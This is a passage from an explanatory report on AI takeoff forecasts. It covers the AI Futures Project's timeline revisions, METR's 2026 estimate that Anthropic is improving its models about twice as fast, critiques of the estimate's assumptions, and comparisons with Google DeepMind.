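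Growing compute also helps less if takeoff starts later, because the forecasters expect compute to grow more slowly in the 2030s. In one test of the public version of the model, takeoff took 2.7 years. Delaying the automated coder until around 2040 lengthened it to a little over four years, almost regardless of which of two inputs caused the delay. Early starts also tend to come with fast takeoffs because the forecasters assumed that if AI improves quickly at coding, it probably improves quickly at research taste. Among runs that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a lower b than the 2025 forecast, about twice the share among all runs.

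Kokotajlo isn't sure this relationship is right. If automation arrives late, companies will have accumulated a vast stock of chips, and the first method that works may use them very inefficiently. Takeoff could then be extremely fast. The model accounts for the larger stock but makes no special allowance for a first method that wastes most of it.

METR's simpler model, which Kwa built in about 15 hours, independently supports the importance of growing compute. In his simulations, the weight on labour relative to compute has little effect on when AI automates 99% of AI research, because both grow fast. The same weight can determine whether progress accelerates at all if hardware is fixed. Even quite severe diminishing returns to software research delay his median date only from 2032 to 2034.

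### What moved the superhuman coder by five years

With median parameters, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the difference into four parts.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI help has less effect before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| The company's compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
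| A shortage of experiment compute slows software research | 1 year |
| Other parameters, mostly about progress in coding | 1 year |

The largest part combines two corrections. One accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which the old model left out. The other changes the speed-up from AIs less capable than the superhuman coder. In the old model, an AI halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, provided half the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If the superhuman coder made research five times faster, the halfway AI would make it about 2.2 times faster. In the new model, the halfway AI provides a much smaller speed-up. About half of the second correction came from fixing a bug, and the rest from replacing an optimistic curve.

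The breakdown is good evidence of how sensitive these forecasts are, though it covers when takeoff starts rather than how long it lasts. About three of the five years come from allowing for diminishing returns and limited experiments, and from assuming that early AI helps less. Another year comes from slower growth in compute and staff. In April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared, the old model put the superhuman coder 21 months away, while the new model would have put it more than six and a half years away.

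Only about 0.6 years of the five-year delay came from AI progressing more slowly than the forecasters had expected, as measured by the length of the coding tasks it could complete. Most of the rest came from the forecasters reconsidering the evidence they already had. The size of the delay also depends on which version of the old model is used for comparison. A version in which task length grew at a steady exponential rate had predicted September 2028, which makes the delay 3.25 years.

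The forecasters' own estimates changed less than their model's. Lifland had already put his median for the superhuman coder at 2030 because he suspected that the old model contained mistakes. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Several newspapers reported a bigger change because they compared the old scenario's most likely year with the new model's median, or attributed Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo.

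### The revisions of April and August 2026

Within months, the forecasts moved most of the way back. The table gives median dates for the automated coder.

| Forecaster | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | January 2030 |
| Halstead | | | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the April revision was mainly a response to new evidence about coding. The model's date for the automated coder depended on METR's time horizon, the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. METR had improved its measurements, and new AIs such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. The forecasters had assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, which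 Kokotajlo lowered to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

Kwa mainly criticized the AI Futures Model's dependence on time horizons. One parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and he found that changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that anyone could estimate this parameter well, because it isn't clear what a time horizon of several years would mean. He also worried about the model's 33 parameters, compared with 8 in his own, because a model with many parameters is easier to fit to the past for the wrong reasons.

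Despite this, Kwa concluded that the main results were fairly robust, because his own model also had AI automating nearly all AI research by the early 2030s. But his model leaves out superhuman research taste, and he presents it as a forecast of when takeoff begins, so it can't confirm the AI Futures Model's results for what happens afterwards.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged the weaknesses of time horizons and added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Coding uplift is a narrower measure than the progress multiplier.

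The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. If the current uplift were 1.2, the date would be about a year later.

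All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs to all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but conceded they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his inputs for the uplift method. The forecasters also still disagree. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were more than two years apart, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

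The August dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, a condition that the group had not made clear before.

### Retraining and research taste

The August revision also made very fast takeoffs less likely. Before the revision, each software improvement made the simulated AI better immediately. The company now has to train an AI with the improvement first, as in Davidson's work on retraining. This change made takeoff somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameters.

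Halstead suspected that the model was missing other delays of this kind, so in his own forecast he gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum gap of six months between the automated coder and TED-AI. He also capped the length of many runs at two, five or ten years, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. Both changes are guesses, but they correct for factors missing from the equations. Epoch AI's warning about the limits of parallel work applies less to this model than to most growth models, because its late stages depend on better taste rather than ever larger workforces.

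The model's treatment of taste is harder to check. It assumes that each equal step up in ability multiplies the value of a researcher's experiments by the same factor. The best researcher in the model is about three standard deviations above the median and gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. A superintelligent researcher is three times as far above the median, so it gets 3.7³, or about 50, times as much. Kwa said he had no idea whether this was right. Lifland pointed to a survey of 12 people, whose answers suggested that the factor is roughly constant between the median researcher and the best. He advised being very cautious about this result, and the survey didn't cover ability above that of the best human.

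Kwa also questioned whether coding and taste are separate skills, since planning a large software project already involves choosing what to try. Another critic argued that taste comes from experience with experiments and goes out of date as the field changes, so an AI that changed the field quickly would have to keep relearning what works. In the model, taste depends only on effective compute. If the critic is right, a shortage of experiments would slow both the growth of taste and its use, and b would be higher than the forecasters estimate.

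Lifland told AXRP that the speed at which AI's taste improves is the most important number for a fast explosion, and that essentially nobody had studied it publicly. By August 2026 the forecasters had seen early results from a P-Zero Research evaluation that suggested faster progress in taste. Lifland raised two of his inputs in response, and the results also influenced Halstead's estimates. Kokotajlo kept his estimates unchanged because they were already high enough.

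The following values of b come from putting the forecasters' August inputs into the taste-only formula, with ideas getting harder to find at the rate in Lifland's December median case. They are not the forecasters' own values.

| Forecaster | Speed at which AI's taste improves | Best researcher compared with median | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 1.2 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 times | 1.07 |
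| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 times | 0.89 |

Three collaborators on the same model thus get results on both sides of the threshold. Their inputs differ by much less than the uncertainty in any one input, so the model can't yet show whether better taste alone would make progress accelerate.

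## Observation inside AI companies in 2026

Every forecast of takeoff needs a figure for how much AI speeds up AI research. Forecasters mostly had to guess it, because AI companies kept the relevant data private. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its AIs about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days after METR published this, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the superhuman researcher to 2027.

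### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The work lasted from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of the company's models. METR also saw test scores for AIs that Anthropic hadn't released, but didn't ask to try those AIs itself.

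The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The method estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every AI together, so an AI can get a score after taking only some of the tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 AIs and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts plot the scores against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a bend. The acceleration is the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it.

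METR found that Anthropic's scores began rising faster in October 2025, at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other methods of analysis gave different results.

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AIs from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

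The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each AI's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 might be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier AIs were too low, or because the company tunes its AIs to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the early scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an inaccurate starting point. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any later pace look faster.

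A single jump in ability would also look like acceleration for a while, but it would mean much less for takeoff because it wouldn't suggest that another jump would follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public AIs could argue that ability jumped when Claude Mythos appeared and that the trend was the same before and after. The scores of the unreleased AIs weaken this argument because they continue along the steeper line. METR dated those AIs by when most of Anthropic's employees could first use them.

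Most of METR's team agreed on the figure of two. The team was less certain about the cause, though it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this.

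AI mostly helped people do research. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

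The missing estimates of algorithmic progress could narrow the range for r, the returns to software research. The missing analysis of bottlenecks might be even more useful. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on whether fast researchers will have to wait for chips, but outsiders can't verify it without the analysis.

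In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) doubts that the acceleration can continue, because experiments still have to wait for chips. METR, which had access to internal data, didn't expect such a shortage within twelve months.

Anthropic also gave the public a slightly more reassuring account of the pace of progress than it gave METR. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July AIs was low, but says they might already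 have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The process also had smaller problems. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. A member of METR's team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Neither problem seems likely to have changed the main estimate. METR's judgement is better evidence than a company's statement about itself, but it comes from a few people, and most of their reasons are secret.

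### From faster progress back to faster researchers

METR's estimate covers overall progress, including growth in training compute. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence, used the estimate to infer how much AI was speeding up the researchers themselves.

Cotra separates software from training compute. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If progress doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast as before. If software had been responsible for two thirds of progress instead of half, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She gives 2.5 to 3 as a reasonable range, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

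Because Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Growth in staff and chips used to offset this, but at the faster pace it no longer does, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain that pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the speed-up needed is perhaps 10 times, though it could be substantially more or less.

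Davidson and Houlden's growth model provides a rough check on the size of that last adjustment. With their median inputs, each extra doubling of software makes further research about 16% slower, and making up for that takes about 1.4 times the labour. Three months of research at 2.5 times the usual pace produces 1.5 extra doublings, so the labour speed-up has to rise by a factor of about 1.7, from 6 to 10. After six months it would have to be around 17. So 10 is plausible, and possibly low.

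Most of the uncertainty comes from METR's estimate. The next table applies Cotra's first two steps to different values of that estimate, assuming that AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale and that software normally accounts for half of progress.

| Overall acceleration | Part due to AI | Software progress | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
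| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| 3 times | 2.4 times | 3.8 times | 15 times |

METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or 3, which correspond to labour speed-ups of about 2 and 15. The calculation widens any uncertainty in its input because it removes the contribution of compute and then squares the result.

### What staff report and what trials measure

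Cotra's figure of 10 is close to the average from informal emoji polls on Slack, in which Anthropic's staff reported that the company's most capable internal AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October 2026. Cotra found the match surprisingly close. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR (2026) had already found, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. When the company published an earlier figure of 4 times, Greenblatt at Redwood Research wanted to know what the question was and how long people had spent answering it.

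People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. *MirrorCode evidence that AI can already do some weeks long coding tasks* quotes an earlier METR trial in which software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had cut their time by 20%. Those early-2025 tools are long obsolete, so the slowdown is not evidence of how AI affects developers' speed in 2026. The misjudgement may well persist, since it comes from the people rather than the tools.

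The developers' estimate was too favourable by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size at Anthropic would reduce the 12 to 8, which is within Cotra's range of 4 to 9. The error could easily be larger, though, because the staff weren't comparing two ways of doing the same task. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. The experiments they used to skip were presumably less promising, so someone who now runs 12 times as many may feel 12 times faster but learn perhaps three or four times as much.

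METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone the same job. METR asked participants to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI, and gave each eight hours of working time. It randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times faster.

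The pilot measures the gain from replacing one AI with a better one, so the total gain from using AI must be larger if Opus 4.6 helped at all. A few such steps could together reach a factor of 10. But speeding up a script is close to an ideal task for AI, since the goal is clear and success can be measured by running time. If all research labour became 1.8 times faster, research would go about 1.4 times faster under Greenblatt's formula.

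The observations can also be used to estimate how much progress gains from faster thinking. If labour is 12 times faster and software progress 2.5 times faster, the exponent on labour speed is about 0.37. Correcting for three months in which easy ideas were used up faster raises it to 0.47. Researchers who work 30 times faster would then make progress between 3.5 and 5 times faster, compared with 7 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. If labour is actually 8 times faster, the range becomes 4.4 to 6.8. These figures are too rough to show that the forecast was wrong, but they do not support the idea that progress speeds up as much as thinking does.

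### More chips for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Anthropic also uses chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the chips used for testing account for a large part of the acceleration METR attributed to AI.

Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers several times more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each chip used for testing becomes more valuable and the company should assign more chips to it. He uses Greenblatt's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on experiment compute. If AI multiplies labour by K and the company responds by multiplying experiment compute by K, progress goes K times faster. On a logarithmic scale, AI labour provides 55% of that gain and the additional chips provide 45%. Applying this split to METR's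 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to additional experiment compute.

Tadepalli infers the additional compute from what a sensible company would do, so a measurement of what Anthropic did could overturn his estimate. He also assumes that another chip for experiments always costs the same. In practice, a company has to buy the chip or take it from training or serving customers, and taking chips becomes more expensive the more it takes. By his calculation, the cost of another chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute before the full 80% could be attributed to AI.

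Without AI, the company would have had little reason to add those chips, so it is fair to attribute the whole 80% to AI. That is the right figure for predicting how fast Anthropic will go while it can still get more chips. The human-only method estimates what AI would achieve on a fixed stock of chips, so only the 44% counts. Under the assumptions in the table above, using the 44% lowers the acceleration due to AI from 1.7 to about 1.4, and the labour speed-up behind it from 6 to about 3.

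This would also limit how long the acceleration could last. Once a company has moved all the chips it can from other uses to experiments, its experiment compute can't grow faster than its total compute.

### The forecast moves to 2027

On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used METR's estimate to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. From a twofold acceleration, 80% of it due to AI, they calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster (roughly 2^0.8). By this estimate, Anthropic was about five months ahead of the fictional company in *AI 2027*.

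This was unlikely under their own model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They now define that arrival as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

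| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The automated share of Anthropic's research tasks keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the capability index keeps adding more speed-up than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
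| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The exponential trend in staff reports gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential may be too cautious, but that the reports may be too optimistic. The third method extrapolates a graph from Anthropic. The company estimates, using ratings by its own AIs, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

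All the forecasters now expect a superhuman researcher in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2028.

Cotra draws a similar conclusion by simple extrapolation. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, the naive result is superintelligence within a year.

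### What the 2027 date depends on

Most of the methods agree to within a year, but they aren't independent, because they draw on METR's assessment, on figures Anthropic produced about itself, or both. If the acceleration in 2026 was smaller than METR thinks, several of the dates will be too early.

The date is sensitive to the November estimate. Lifland and colleagues use a speed-up from AI of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The speed-up minus one therefore rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it grows exponentially, as in the group's August method, it doubles every 3.3 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's original multiplier of 25 for software corresponds to overall progress about 13 times faster. At the current rate of growth, the speed-up would reach that level in about 14 months, at the start of 2028. With a November figure of 1.4, the speed-up would reach it in the spring of 2029,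 and with a figure of 1.3, in the middle of 2031.

All three figures are compatible with METR's range. Using 1.7 instead of 1.3 changes both the starting point and the estimated rate of growth.

The earliest date in the table, February 2027, comes from running the AI Futures Model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. This is a standard way to update a model on new evidence, and it works well if the model is roughly right. But even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of runs had reached that speed-up by then, and those runs may have reached it for reasons that don't match what happened at Anthropic.

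In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That seems hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to training on its own. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* also answers no, based on early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval test. If AI's taste is worse than the surviving runs imply, the speed-up must be coming from somewhere else, such as faster coding or more experiments. That progress would be just as real, but it would be weaker evidence of when AI will be able to replace researchers.

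The forecasters' other results support the same conclusion. When they also required runs to match the speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. Their extrapolation of taste alone, which starts from a lower level of taste, gives a date five to seven months later than February. They looked into why their model had been wrong, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Forecasters can reasonably change a forecast a lot in response to surprising evidence before anyone knows why it was surprising. The forecast should probably also become less certain, and the range of 35% to 65% for the more distant milestone partly reflects this.

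The condition about a deliberate slowdown may also matter. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve AI more slowly. METR's measurements show no sign that Anthropic had slowed down by the end of October.

### Other companies and other measures

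By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind. It found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the lab's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The new AI had scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

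This is the best evidence against treating Anthropic's experience as typical. AI wrote most of Google's production code too, so the companies seem to differ more in what they gain from AI than in how much they use it. Amdahl's law would predict a smaller gain at a company where other parts of the work hadn't sped up. Google may also have started later, or its index may be worse at detecting a recent change. Both companies graded themselves on internal tests, and only Anthropic's results had an outside reviewer.

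By late November, Google DeepMind's chief sounded more like Anthropic. In an interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu attributed Gemini's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why Is Gemini Suddenly Good Again?", 2026). He had a reason to advertise the lab's methods, because the research firm SemiAnalysis had written in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier AI lab. His statement and the October report can both be true. AI might have contributed a lot to each new Gemini without speeding up progress, if ideas were getting harder to find at the same time. Or the lab's research may have sped up that autumn. An interview can't settle which happened, and Google has published no measurement that does.

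Public benchmarks show some sign that progress has sped up across the industry. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record from 169 to 174, above the earlier trend. Those five points equal about four months of progress at the earlier rate. A single record can't distinguish a lasting speedup from a single jump, which is why METR needed the scores of unreleased AIs to argue against a single jump.

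Measuring acceleration will probably get harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's tests are becoming less able to measure the abilities that matter for AI research. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, with AIs already getting nearly everything right. When a test has little room left for improvement, a better AI's score depends heavily on the statistical assumptions. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under these conditions.

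Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), question how much even a large acceleration would change. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do, and they don't assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence.

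Part of their argument is about the wider economy, where organisations such as hospitals and ministries adopt new methods at their own speed. This is a reason not to assume that the rest of the world would notice a software explosion within the same year. It doesn't count against a fast takeoff as the forecasters define it, because the explosion could happen inside one company before any of those organisations had changed.

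They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which challenges the forecasts for 2027 more directly. METR's estimate of twice the old pace covers only well-specified tasks. Choosing which experiment to run is open-ended, and it takes months to find out whether the choice was good. If AI is improving twice as fast at what Anthropic can grade and no faster at what it can't, AI will develop research taste later than the index suggests. Coding would then keep getting faster while people still decided what to try, and the speed-up would level off near 15 times, Lifland's approximate limit for what unlimited coding labour could achieve.
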